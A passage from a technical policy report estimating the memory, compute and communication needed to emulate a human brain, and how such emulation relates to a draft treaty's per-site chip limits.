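If N is 16, the second premise holds by a factor of hundreds, at least for networks that store their synapses. It is much less certain if N is 8,000, the number of H100s that could repeat Grok 4's training run in two years. The example would fit under that limit at 4 bytes per synapse, but not at 7.

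### Equal ratings, unequal machines

The arithmetic and memory estimates differ so much because a simulation performs very few operations on each piece of data it fetches. An H100 can perform about 300 of its rated operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but a synaptic event involves only one or two operations for 16 bytes (own arithmetic). A training program fetches a block of the model's parameters and uses it on thousands of words at once, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy.

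Processors keep recently used data close by to avoid slow fetches, but this doesn't help much with synapses. A neuron that fires five times a second needs its list of synapses every 200 milliseconds on average, and by then other data have usually replaced it. NEST's delivery code jumps between what *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* calls "essentially random memory locations", so the processor cannot easily predict what to fetch next. When Schöfmann and colleagues timed the phases of their simulation, spike delivery took the most time and updating the neurons the least.

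The treaty's unit ignores memory, so two machines rated at 16 H100-equivalents can differ greatly in how large a brain simulation they can hold. Using the H200, which has more memory than the H100, would reduce the number of chips needed in the worked example from 5,000–31,000 to 2,800–17,700 (own arithmetic), a drop of more than 40 percent.

Older and more general processors have even more memory relative to their rating. The table shows how much hardware of each kind would fit within a limit of 16 H100-equivalents if the limit applied to all of them (own arithmetic, rounded).

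| Hardware | Number within the limit | Total memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1.3 terabytes | 54 terabytes/s |
| H200 | 16 | 2.3 terabytes | 77 terabytes/s |
| A100 (80 GB version) | 50 | 4 terabytes | 100 terabytes/s |
| LineShine node | 32 | 18 terabytes | 260 terabytes/s (fastest memory only) |
| Fugaku node | 1,171 | 37 terabytes | 1,200 terabytes/s |
| K processor | 30,937 | 495 terabytes | 2,000 terabytes/s |

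In the last row, more than a third of the K computer would stay within the limit, with enough memory for the whole worked example at 4 bytes per synapse. It would draw almost 5 megawatts, compared with about 11 kilowatts for 16 H100s, and its memory would still be four times too slow for real time (own arithmetic). Nobody would build such a machine today, but it shows that a simulator can use chips with a lot of memory instead of chips with fast arithmetic, and the draft's limit does not discourage this.

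Some chips have very little memory for their processing power. Schöfmann and colleagues used four Graphcore IPUs, AI chips that keep all their working data in fast memory beside the processor cores. The four chips count as about 1.4 H100-equivalents and simulate a square millimetre of cortex faster than real time, but they have less than 4 gigabytes of this memory in total. At the same number of synapses per chip, the worked example's 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 1.3 million IPUs, or 470,000 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). The fastest hardware for a small network could therefore be a very poor choice for simulating a cortex under a chip limit.

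*Neuromorphic* chips, which are designed for spiking networks, fit the unit worst. BrainScaleS-2 represents neurons with analogue circuits, so a formula that counts multiplications doesn't describe what it does. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, each chip has 131,072 synapses. A network of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 760 million chips (own arithmetic), so whether the treaty counts them matters little in practice for now.

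### What fits under sixteen

The 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s can hold about 5 × 10¹⁰ synapses at 25 bytes each, which is 1/2,000 of the number in the worked example. At 7 bytes each, it could hold about 1.8 × 10¹¹ (own arithmetic). An undeclared laboratory could therefore simulate a useful piece of brain, but nothing close to a human cortex.

The standard model that Schöfmann and colleagues use has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. At 25 bytes per synapse, sixteen H100s could hold about 170 copies, which would represent 170 square millimetres of cortex, roughly the area of a thumbnail. The human cortex is about 1,500 times that area (own arithmetic).

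The macaque model of 32 visual areas, with its 24.2 billion synapses, also fits comfortably. Golosio and colleagues first ran it on 32 V100s, one per area, because a V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory. Leonardo's A100s have more memory, so they could put several areas on one GPU. Their program weights each area by its neurons and incoming connections, then distributes the areas so that the GPUs carry similar loads.

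This reduced the number of GPUs from 32 to 8, but the total memory stayed at 512 gigabytes (32 × 16 and 8 × 64). Four A100s were not enough. The eight A100s count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, but matching their memory would take seven H100s (own arithmetic). Under the draft, a laboratory could keep either set without declaring it, and most current research on networks of this size could continue undisturbed.

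A mouse cortex of point neurons is about the largest whole cortex that might fit in the memory of 16 H100s. With 10 million neurons and 5,000 synapses each, it would have 5 × 10¹⁰ synapses, which would just fit at 25 bytes per synapse (own arithmetic). More detailed neuron models would need more memory.

### Wiring from a rule

Programs can save memory by generating each connection from a random seed when they need it instead of storing it. This can greatly shrink a network, and Feng and colleagues report that it had little effect on running time. It would not bring the worked example under 16 H100s, however, because the neurons alone, at a kilobyte each, would need about 250. Even with no synapse records to read, each event would move at least 8 bytes to update the target's running total, or 4 petabytes per second in all. That requires about 1,200 H100s in real time (own arithmetic).

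Generating synapses also adds arithmetic, which the treaty counts. If the program needed 50 operations (a guess) to work out the target, strength and delay of each synapse, 5 × 10¹⁴ events per second would add 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or 25 H100-equivalents, which is more than the whole allowance (own arithmetic). Even so, about a thousand H100s is a large improvement on 5,000 to 31,000, and it would bring a cortex-sized simulation well below a limit of 8,000.

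An emulation probably cannot make this saving, because its synapses would come from a scan and change with learning. Feng and colleagues' method works only for connections that a modeller has defined by probabilities and that stay fixed during the run.

Storing an arbitrary list of connections takes a lot of memory. *The Impact of On-chip Communication on Memory Technologies for Neuromorphic Systems* (2018) calculates that a million neurons with unrestricted wiring need about 38.7 gigabytes, or 40.5 kilobytes per neuron, just to record where spikes go. Designers of neuromorphic chips therefore usually restrict which connections a user can make. For the worked example, the same formula gives about 5.8 bytes per synapse, which would fill the memory of 7,300 H100s before any connection strengths are stored (own arithmetic).

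A more compact encoding could reduce the memory needed. If each neuron's 5,000 targets could be anywhere among 20 billion neurons, no encoding could record a typical list in less than about 23 bits, or 3 bytes, per synapse. But most cortical connections are short. If all of a neuron's targets were among the nearest million neurons, about 9 bits would be enough. The program could calculate delays from distances instead of storing them, and one byte might be enough for the strength. That makes about 2 bytes per synapse, or some 2,700 H100s for the whole example (own arithmetic). These are theoretical limits, and software that had to unpack such dense records 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second would run more slowly.

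A rule could arguably save more space. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, so it cannot list 10¹⁴ connections. A growing brain must follow rules much shorter than the wiring they produce. If researchers discovered those rules, they might generate a typical human brain and store only how a particular person's brain differs from it. However, those differences include the accidents of development and everything the person has learned, and nobody knows how much space they would need. If they affect most synapses, the saving would be small.

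Existing software is not ready to simulate wiring measured from a scanned brain. NEST GPU creates synapses from rules each time it builds a network. The computers at both ends of a connection run the same random number generator from the same seed, so they generate the same wiring without exchanging messages. To simulate a scanned brain, they would have to load the connections from a file. Golosio and colleagues leave efficient loading of complete wiring diagrams to future work.

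## How biological detail changes the number of chips

The estimates so far assumed point neurons and synapses of fixed strength. A faithful emulation may need much more detail, or possibly less, which could change E by a factor of millions.

According to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), emulating a brain depends on *scale separation*, which means that there is some level below which the details hardly affect what a person thinks or does. Nobody knows where that level is. Old computers have scale separation, so someone can emulate one by copying its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits, because small variations in current don't change the bits. In a turbulent fluid, small swirls keep altering large ones, so nobody can predict the flow without computing the small swirls too.

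### From spikes to proteins

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. The table gives their estimates of the computing needed to simulate a human brain in real time at five of these levels. The conversions to H100s are this report's own rounded calculations, based on 990 TFLOP/s and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip.

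| Level | What the model computes | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents for the arithmetic | Memory (terabytes) | H100s for the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 50 | 630 |
| Spiking network | Spikes and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion currents in compartments | 10²² | 10 million | 10,000 | 130,000 |
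| Metabolism | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 10⁶ | 13 million |
| Proteins | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 100 billion | 10⁷ | 130 million |

The spiking-network row should read 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, not 10¹⁸, because Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ synapses, ten operations per synapse and 1,000 steps a second. The corrected figure is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, just above the limit of 8,000 that would prevent a repeat of Grok 4's training run. The printed figure is well below that limit. In the electrophysiology row, they state that a compartment needs 1,000 operations per millisecond but count those operations ten times in each millisecond. Counting them once gives 10²¹ FLOP/s, or a million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). They call their numbers "quite debatable" and intend them only as orders of magnitude.

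For a spiking network, memory requires far more chips than arithmetic does, as in the worked example. At the electrophysiology level and finer, arithmetic requires more chips than memory, because a compartmental model does a lot of computing for each number it stores. The treaty's unit ignores memory, so it reflects the chips needed for a detailed emulation better than those needed for a simple one.

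Ten million H100s would fill a hundred clusters the size of xAI's original Colossus. At 700 watts each, ten billion H100s would draw 7 terawatts, about twice the world's average electricity generation (own arithmetic).

At the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, the consensus in an informal poll was that the necessary level of detail lies somewhere between spiking networks and metabolism. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might have to track protein complexes, though later ones could mostly omit them. Within the consensus range alone, the arithmetic required varies by a factor of ten million. Under a limit of 16 chips, the level of detail hardly matters, since even the population model would need 630 H100s to hold its data. Under a limit of 8,000 chips, a spiking network is near the limit on arithmetic but far over it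 on memory, and anything more detailed exceeds the limit at least a hundredfold.

### Matching a brain's abilities is a different task

Discussions of AI often use a much lower number. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how powerful a computer must be to do what a brain can do. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded in a summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about one H100-equivalent, is more likely than not to be enough. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the same figure as a benchmark for estimating how many digital minds could exist.

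This figure doesn't belong in the second premise, because Carlsmith's computer may run any software that performs the tasks equally well, just as a calculator multiplies without copying neurons. An emulation has to reach its results through the same internal steps as one particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

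If Carlsmith is right, an AI as capable as a person might run on a machine far too small to emulate any actual person.

### Estimates from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and estimate them for two cases. The simpler case uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one uses neurons that each have five compartments with ion channels, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen after repeated use. The researchers warn that this isn't an upper bound, because highly detailed neurons could need hundreds of compartments.

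On its project website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That would take about 10,000 H100s for the arithmetic and 13,000 to 38,000 for the memory (own calculation).

The arithmetic is more than 3,000 times what the worked example needed for a cortex-sized network of point neurons. Much of the gap probably comes from how often the program updates synapses. A *time-based* program updates every synapse at every step, typically 10,000 times a second. An *event-driven* program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, as the worked example assumed, so a synapse that carries five spikes a second needs five updates instead of 10,000. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, event-driven synapses would reduce the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude even with five-compartment neurons, although the neurons'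 own equations would still have to run at every step. Sandberg and Bostrom expected little further gain from making the neurons event-driven too, because spikes reach a densely connected neuron almost continuously.

Estimates from the same project differ. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives 1 to 10 million operations per second for a neuron and its synapses. For 86 billion neurons, that is 90 to 870 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic), less than a tenth of what the website implies. For a mouse brain, the full report gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the website 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵. Both give 1 to 2 terabytes of memory for the mouse brain, so the lower computing estimates may assume event-driven synapses.

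A simulation can also run slower than its chips' rated arithmetic speed would allow. Schons reports that the Digital Brain ran 120 times slower than real time because the links between its GPUs limited its speed.

### What compartments have cost in practice

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku allows a rough check against a real machine. It used about 2,000 H100-equivalents and took up to 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. If speed increased in proportion to the number of chips, the simulation would need 64,000 H100-equivalents to run in real time, or about 7,100 per million neurons. The table repeats this calculation for three other runs and scales each to the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex (own arithmetic, rounded). One of those runs, which Sandberg and Bostrom describe, simulated 22 million neurons on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer in 2006.

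| Run | Compartments per neuron | Synapses per neuron | H100-equivalents per million neurons in real time | Scaled to a human cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas | Point neuron | 5,900 | 15 | 230,000 |
| NEST on K, 2013 | Point neuron | 6,000 | 60 | 950,000 |
| Blue Gene, 2006 | 6 | 500 | 13 | 200,000 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Hundreds | 2,900 | 7,100 | 110 million |

By this measure, a neuron in the mouse cortex model needs 120 to 490 times as much computing as a point neuron. But the Blue Gene run is a reason for caution about this scaling. Its six-compartment neurons appear to need less computing than K's point neurons, probably because each had only a twelfth as many synapses.

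The figure of 110 million may be too low. Human cortical neurons each have roughly 10,000 incoming connections, over three times as many as neurons in the mouse model. The branches of the model's neurons also conduct signals passively, and simulating branches with active ion channels would require more computing.

The estimate may also be too high, because Fugaku ran at less than 2 percent of its peak speed. The 7.31 petaflop/s that Feng and colleagues cite works out to about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second. At full rated speed, about 420,000 H100-equivalents could do the same work for a human cortex (own arithmetic). No real program would come close to full speed, but better software could get closer than the Fugaku run did.

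The weakest step is the assumption that 32 times as many chips would make the simulation 32 times faster. Each Fugaku node held only about 62 neurons. With 32 times as many nodes, each would hold about two neurons and would probably spend most of its time waiting for spikes from other nodes.

Still, the measurement gives some support to the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed about 10¹¹ operations per second for each neuron, assuming each had 10,000 compartments. The simulated mouse neurons had only hundreds of compartments, but the run still used about a quarter as many operations per neuron. Real software evidently uses many more operations per compartment than the roadmap assumed, so ten million H100-equivalents for a compartmental brain isn't obviously an exaggeration.

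### Simple neurons or detailed ones

The best evidence for simple models comes from the fruit fly. Schons describes a model of more than 127,000 neurons that Philip Shiu and colleagues built from the fly's wiring diagram. They successfully checked it against circuits that control feeding and grooming in real flies. For these behaviours, an accurate wiring diagram seems to matter more than the inner workings of each cell. It is unclear whether this also holds for human memory and reasoning.

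Simple equations can also mimic complicated ones. In a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, his two-variable neuron model needs 13 operations per simulated millisecond and shows 21 features of real neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which computes the ion currents behind a spike, needs 1,200 and shows 19 of them. However, Izhikevich was judging his own model, and the comparison leaves out dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the behaviour of Izhikevich's model can change with the size of the time step.

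A compromise on biological detail may be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the view that two to five compartments often suffice to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other. Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, suggests that computing may be less of an obstacle than people assume, especially if a circuit-level simulation is enough, though the two camps disagree about whether it is.

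One argument for simulating neurons in detail is that inputs to the same dendritic branch can interact, so parts of a single neuron can behave like a small network. Sandberg and Bostrom think point neurons may be unable to reproduce this. Chemistry matters too, since neuromodulators and hormones can switch a network from one firing pattern to another. Small causes can also have large effects, as in experiments where stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed.

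An emulation may not need to compute every detail. The brain is noisy, and people remain themselves despite this, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random variation. Tadashi Yamazaki, who co-led the mouse project, prefers detailed models. He said in the University of Electro-Communications release that "God is in the details", but he offers no test that a simpler model failed.

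The 2025 project has two standards. According to the website, a "minimal" emulation needs accurate wiring and at least point neurons. Schons's "biologically faithful" emulation also needs detailed compartments, interacting neuromodulators, connections that grow and disappear, and a virtual body. Moving from the first standard to the second could raise E from tens of thousands of H100s to millions.

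Zanichelli and colleagues want to settle the question in worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, whose nervous systems are small enough to measure thoroughly. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity, map the wiring and molecules of the same brain, and find out which details a model needs to behave correctly. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly suggest using the most detailed model available as a standard for judging simpler ones. A clear result in a fly would be better evidence than a poll, though it might not apply to humans.

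Until then, all these figures are subject to Arkhipov's caution to GeekWire that a model isn't complete or accurate just because it runs on a supercomputer. A chip count measures only the hardware needed to run a particular model.

### What learning costs

Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation whose synapses never change to be a confused mind "trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form lasting memories. It might hold a thought for a while, because short-term memory may depend on continuing activity, but it would forget each day's work and so be of little use for research that takes years.

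Under *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, a common learning rule, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The program therefore has to store extra information about each synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom think a handful of variables would cover most of what experimenters have observed. In the worked example, which has 10¹⁴ synapses, each additional 4-byte variable per synapse would fill the memory of 5,000 H100s (own arithmetic).

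The program also has to move more data, because it must write a synapse's record back after each spike arrives, then read and rewrite it when the receiving neuron fires. If the record takes 8 bytes, the data moved for each synaptic event rises from 16 bytes to about 40, and the number of H100s needed to move the data fast enough rises from 2,400 to 6,000 (own arithmetic). The real number could be higher, because simulators store synapses from the same sending neuron together, which scatters a receiving neuron's inputs across memory.

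Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2007 simulation that used this learning rule on a Blue Gene machine with 4,096 processors. It had 8 million Izhikevich neurons with 6,300 synapses each and ran only ten times slower than real time, although the neurons fired rarely. Simple learning rules may therefore multiply the hardware needed by a small number rather than by thousands.

Simulating learning in more biological detail could require many more chips. About 200 chemicals take part in synaptic plasticity, and storing one byte for each at every synapse would fill the memory of 250,000 H100s (own arithmetic). Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that many of these chemicals are redundant. Lasting changes also depend on gene activity, but this takes minutes to hours, so a simulation could update it much less often than the voltages.

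Neither of the cases that Zanichelli and colleagues worked out includes long-term plasticity. Their estimates are for a brain that can't form new memories.

### The rest of the brain and a body

The 70 billion neurons outside the cortex are mostly granule cells with few synapses. Simulated as point neurons at a kilobyte each, they would add only about 900 H100s (own arithmetic). A compartmental model of them would need more chips, though granule cells are small and should need few compartments. The requirements for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are harder to estimate because nobody knows how much of what they do affects thought. Zanichelli and colleagues leave glia out of both cases.

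Simulating a body and its surroundings would need very little computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolate from an existing model of 30 muscles to about 100 TFLOP/s for a whole body, and allow several hundred more for convincing sights, sounds and other sensations. The total is roughly one H100-equivalent (own arithmetic).

People disagree about how closely an emulation's body must match the original. Some argue that a person's skills and moods depend on the particular body they developed in. Others reply that people lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that new emulations may need time to learn to use unfamiliar bodies, which would require synapses that can change.

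## Why real time is hard to reach and ties a simulation to one site

A site with enough memory for every synapse may still run a brain model much more slowly than real time. Its processors have to exchange spikes thousands of times for each simulated second, and adding chips doesn't shorten the time messages take to travel. This delay is also relevant to the third premise, that the chips must form one cluster at one site, because messages between distant buildings take even longer.

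### One cycle of a simulation

Most programs for large networks repeat a cycle of four phases, which Schöfmann and colleagues call update, collocate, communicate and deliver:

1. Each processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and records which ones have fired.
2. It gathers their spikes into messages.
3. The processors exchange the messages.
4. Each processor looks up the synapses that the incoming spikes reach. It adds their strengths to the receiving neurons' inputs, at the step when each spike is due.

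The *minimum delay*, the shortest time a spike takes to reach another neuron in the model, determines how long a cycle can be. If it is 1 ms, a spike on one processor takes at least 1 ms to affect a neuron on another, so each processor can compute 1 ms of activity by itself before it needs the spikes from all the others. Modellers often use minimum delays between 0.1 and 1.5 ms. The standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, known as the microcircuit, has a minimum delay of 0.1 ms, the same as its time step, so the processors exchange spikes at every step.

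To run in real time, a computer must finish each cycle within the minimum delay. If that delay is 0.1 ms, the computer must complete 10,000 cycles a second, with 100 microseconds for all four phases of each cycle.

### Why extra chips stop helping

Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, modelled the time T that a simulation takes on n processor cores:

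T = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n

The first term is the computing, which the cores share. The second is the delay from sending messages in rounds. In an efficient exchange, each core swaps spikes with one partner, then passes everything it has collected to a different partner. The collection doubles in each round, so 1,000 cores need ten rounds. Every round adds a fixed delay, β, however short the message. The third term is the time needed to move the data, which hardly changes once there are more than a few cores.

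Extra cores reduce only the first term. Doubling the number of cores halves that term but adds a round of messages, so once the first term is below 2β, another doubling slows the run (own arithmetic).

Zenke and Gerstner tested this on four 16-core machines connected by Ethernet. On a single machine, extra cores made a network of 4,000 neurons run about ten times faster. When they spread the same network over all four machines, their own simulator, Auryn, slowed down as they added cores. A larger network of 25,000 neurons ran at most about five times faster than real time, however many cores they used. They concluded that communication would limit such clusters to about ten times real-time speed.

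These networks ran at ten times real time, but they were tiny and exchanged spikes only every 0.8 ms of simulated time, which works out to 80 microseconds per exchange. With a minimum delay of 0.1 ms, the same machines would have only 20 microseconds of each cycle left for computing if they were to keep up with real time (own arithmetic).

Supercomputers have much faster links. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a message to make one hop on LineShine, the machine that ran CerebroSim. An exchange among its 18,432 nodes in 15 rounds would take at least 16 microseconds, about a sixth of a 0.1 ms cycle (own arithmetic). Latency alone does not rule out simulating a whole brain in real time in one building. But 16 microseconds is a best case that excludes the time spent moving data and waiting for the slowest processor to finish.

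That wait can be long. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that in their fastest configuration, the busiest of the chips' parallel threads handles about 18 synaptic events per step, while the average is fewer than three, and all the other threads wait for the busiest one. Learning makes the work more uneven, because each spike then triggers changes to synapses as well as deliveries. Zenke and Gerstner found that two processes finished each cycle at nearly the same moment with fixed synapses, but further apart with learning on. Learning also made a 10,000-neuron network about 2.5 times slower on a single core in Auryn, and about 3.5 times slower in NEST. Real time would therefore be harder to reach for an emulation that has to form memories than for the fixed networks that hold most speed records.

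### Ways to hide the wait

*Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) describes collective communication, in which all the processors exchange spikes together, as the current bottleneck for large distributed simulations. Programmers can reduce the time it takes in several ways.

A simulator can save time by computing while messages are travelling. MONET exchanges spikes twice in each minimum delay, so the spikes from one half of the interval can travel while the processors work on the next half. A cycle then takes as long as the slower of the two activities instead of both together. Computing hides all of the travel time only if it takes at least as long. CerebroSim's efficiency fell when half a brain was spread over all 18,432 nodes, because the computing finished before the messages arrived.

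Most spikes also don't have to arrive immediately. In CerebroSim the average delay is 75.7 steps, though the shortest is one step. If a step is 0.1 ms, a spike has an average of about 7.6 ms to arrive (own arithmetic). This slack allows the program to send spikes early. The shortest delays in a brain are mostly between neighbouring neurons, and engineers can put many of these neighbours on the same chip.

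A riskier method is to let processors run ahead without waiting. In *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the processors synchronise only once every several steps. If a spike arrives late, the program rewinds the neurons it should have reached and recomputes their activity. If this shows that one of them did not fire, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the spike it had already sent. On a model of several areas of a marmoset's brain, using up to 174 nodes, this and other communication changes made the simulation up to 1.4 times faster than the original simulator. The gain is useful but small, given that the largest runs have been 15 to 2,400 times slower than real time.

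### The speeds that simulators have reached

Modellers use the microcircuit, with its 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, to compare machines. The table shows some of the speeds that Schöfmann and colleagues collected or measured. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and SpiNNaker is a brain-simulation machine made of many small processors.

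| Hardware | Year | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1.00 |
| One server with two processors | 2022 | 0.67 |
| Two such servers | 2022 | 0.53 |
| One RTX 4090 gaming GPU | 2023 | 0.27 |
| 35 FPGA boards (neuroAIx) | 2023 | 0.05 |
| 8 Graphcore IPUs | 2026 | 0.064 |
| 4 Graphcore IPUs | 2026 | 0.044 |

The four IPUs ran the network 22.7 times faster than real time, while eight ran it at most 15.6 times faster. A cycle took 4.4 microseconds on four chips and 6.4 on eight (own arithmetic). With eight, each chip had half as much work, but the spikes had to cross more boundaries between chips, which added more time than the smaller workload saved. Doubling the number of ordinary servers did cut the running time, but only by about a fifth.

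Simulations have sped up more from better chips than from using more of them. A single V100 GPU ran the microcircuit at a real-time factor of 1.83 in 2018, and the RTX 4090 ran it nearly seven times faster five years later (own arithmetic). Schöfmann and colleagues attribute most such gains to newer chips. These gains would be harder to get under a halt, because the MIRI draft would restrict research into better chips and each newer chip would use up more of a site's allowance.

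A larger model loses much of this speed. The macaque model ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 V100s. Each GPU held about 2.5 times as many synapses as the microcircuit has, so if the work grew in proportion, a V100 with that load should have run 4.6 times slower than real time (own arithmetic). Different software and firing rates may partly explain the remaining factor of about three. But Golosio and colleagues name spike communication between nodes as the main bottleneck in large simulations of point neurons, so it probably explains much of the difference.

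Nobody keeps an official record of the largest network run in real time, and which one counts depends on the level of detail required. With steps of 0.1 ms and thousands of individually stored synapses per neuron, the best-documented example is still the microcircuit. The next standard models have at least ten times as many neurons, too many for the IPUs' fast memory. In 2019 Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues reported running a much larger but simpler network in real time, a cerebellum of about a billion neurons, roughly the size of a cat's, with steps of 1 ms. Most of its neurons are granule cells with very few inputs, so the result is weak evidence about simulating a cortex.

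A human cortex has 160 trillion synapses, about 530,000 times as many as the microcircuit (own arithmetic). Judging by the microcircuit speeds, the earlier estimate that 2,400 H100s could move the worked example's data in real time also looks optimistic. At 3.2 spikes per second, an RTX 4090 running the microcircuit delivers about 3.6 × 10⁹ synaptic events a second, so the worked example's 5 × 10¹⁴ events a second would take about 140,000 RTX 4090s (own arithmetic). The number of H100s needed could be far lower, because such a small network probably doesn't keep the GPU fully busy and an H100 has over three times the memory bandwidth. Even so, the 5,000 to 31,000 H100s that can hold the network may not be enough to run it in real time.

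Adding chips would narrow the gap up to a point, since each chip would have fewer synapses to process, but the IPU result shows that this benefit can run out early. Real-time emulation of a cortex also needs fast links, software that places neurons sensibly, and enough work on each chip to keep it busy while spikes travel between chips. Without these, more chips would probably allow a large simulation but not a fast one.

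### How far apart the chips can be

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, or 20 km in 0.1 ms. If computing leaves half of a 0.1 ms cycle for travel, the cable can be at most 10 km long, or 5 km if the receiving computer has to reply in the same cycle (own arithmetic). Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds further delay. A simulation that exchanges every spike within 0.1 ms therefore has to stay on one campus, or at most in one city.

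This calculation assumes that spikes on every connection must arrive quickly, which suits a randomly wired network but not a real brain. Delays within an area of the macaque cortex can be as short as 0.1 ms, but delays between areas are in the range of milliseconds (Lober, 2024, *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale multi-area model simulations*). Engineers could therefore keep each area at a single site and exchange spikes between sites less often. If the shortest delay between two sites were 4 ms, and half of that were available for the signal to travel, the cable could be 400 km long (own arithmetic).

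The natural place to divide a brain is between its hemispheres. A spike travelling 10 cm between them at 10 metres per second takes 10 ms (own arithmetic), though speeds vary widely with the thickness of the fibre. The thickest fibres are the fastest and would leave the least time, but probably still enough for computers in two neighbouring cities to exchange signals.

So physics doesn't require all the chips of an emulation to be at one site, and the third premise is too strong as it stands. Only the chips simulating the same piece of brain with short internal delays have to stay together. Dividing the worked example in two would still leave about 2,500 to 15,500 H100s at each site, hundreds of times more than 16. To get down to 16 chips per site, engineers would have to cut the network into at least 310 pieces, each with about 8 square centimetres of cortex if they covered a whole human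 cortex (own arithmetic). Many of the cuts would run through areas where neighbouring neurons communicate in a fraction of a millisecond, so those sites would again have to be close together.

The faster a simulation runs, the closer together its parts must be. At 120,000 times real time, the slowest speed that fits Yudkowsky's scenario, a 0.1 ms cycle would have to finish in 0.8 nanoseconds. Light travels about 17 cm through fibre in that time (own arithmetic). Connections with a 10 ms delay could span about 17 metres. A mind that fast would have to fit in a large room, with each tightly connected part in a space about as wide as a hand, and no GPU cluster is built that way.

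### Traffic between two halves of a brain

Most spikes that cross between the hemispheres do so through the corpus callosum, a bundle usually said to have about 200 million fibres. Suppose each fibre carries five spikes a second and the computer uses 4 bytes to identify the fibre each time. Two sites that each simulate one hemisphere would then exchange (own arithmetic):

2 × 10⁸ fibres × 5 spikes per second × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits per second, or 32 Gbit/s

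This total for both directions is less than a tenth of the speed of one 400 Gbit/s network adapter, so an ordinary connection between data centres could carry it. The total is small because the sender transmits each spike once, and the receiving site stores the synapses and uses them to identify which neurons the spike reaches.

In a randomly wired network, almost every spike would have to cross. In the worked example with 20 billion neurons, this traffic would be about 3,200 Gbit/s, a hundred times the estimate for a real brain (own arithmetic).

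Traffic of 32 Gbit/s is slightly above the 25 Gbit/s at which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster, but the difference is too small to mean much. The traffic would be about 20 Gbit/s at the microcircuit's average of 3.2 spikes a second, and 64 Gbit/s at ten spikes a second (own arithmetic). Addresses and timing information in each message would add to these figures, as would the smaller bundles of fibres that also join the hemispheres.

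Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips that share a workload count as one cluster at any connection speed, so this calculation is legally unimportant.

The third premise would matter under a treaty that counted chips building by building. Suppose the treaty allowed 8,000 H100-equivalents per building and the emulation needed 15,000, the figure for 12 bytes per synapse. The emulation would not fit in one building, but it could be split between two, with 7,500 in each. A per-building limit near the size of an emulation would therefore be much weaker than it looks, though a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per building would still be far too low for an emulation.

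Training an AI model generally tolerates slow links better than a real-time emulation does, since it has no fixed pace to keep.

### What a slower emulation could do

An emulation needs to run in real time only when it has to keep up with the outside world. Zenke and Gerstner give robotics and some experiments on living tissue as examples, because the robot or tissue does not slow down to match the simulation. A simulated body and surroundings can slow down along with the brain, and an emulated person would notice nothing odd until they dealt with someone outside the simulation.

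The table shows what different speeds would mean in practice (own arithmetic, rounded).

| Real-time factor | Time to give a one-minute answer | Time to live through one day | Experience during a 50-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 1 day | 50 years |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 10 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2.7 years | 18 days |

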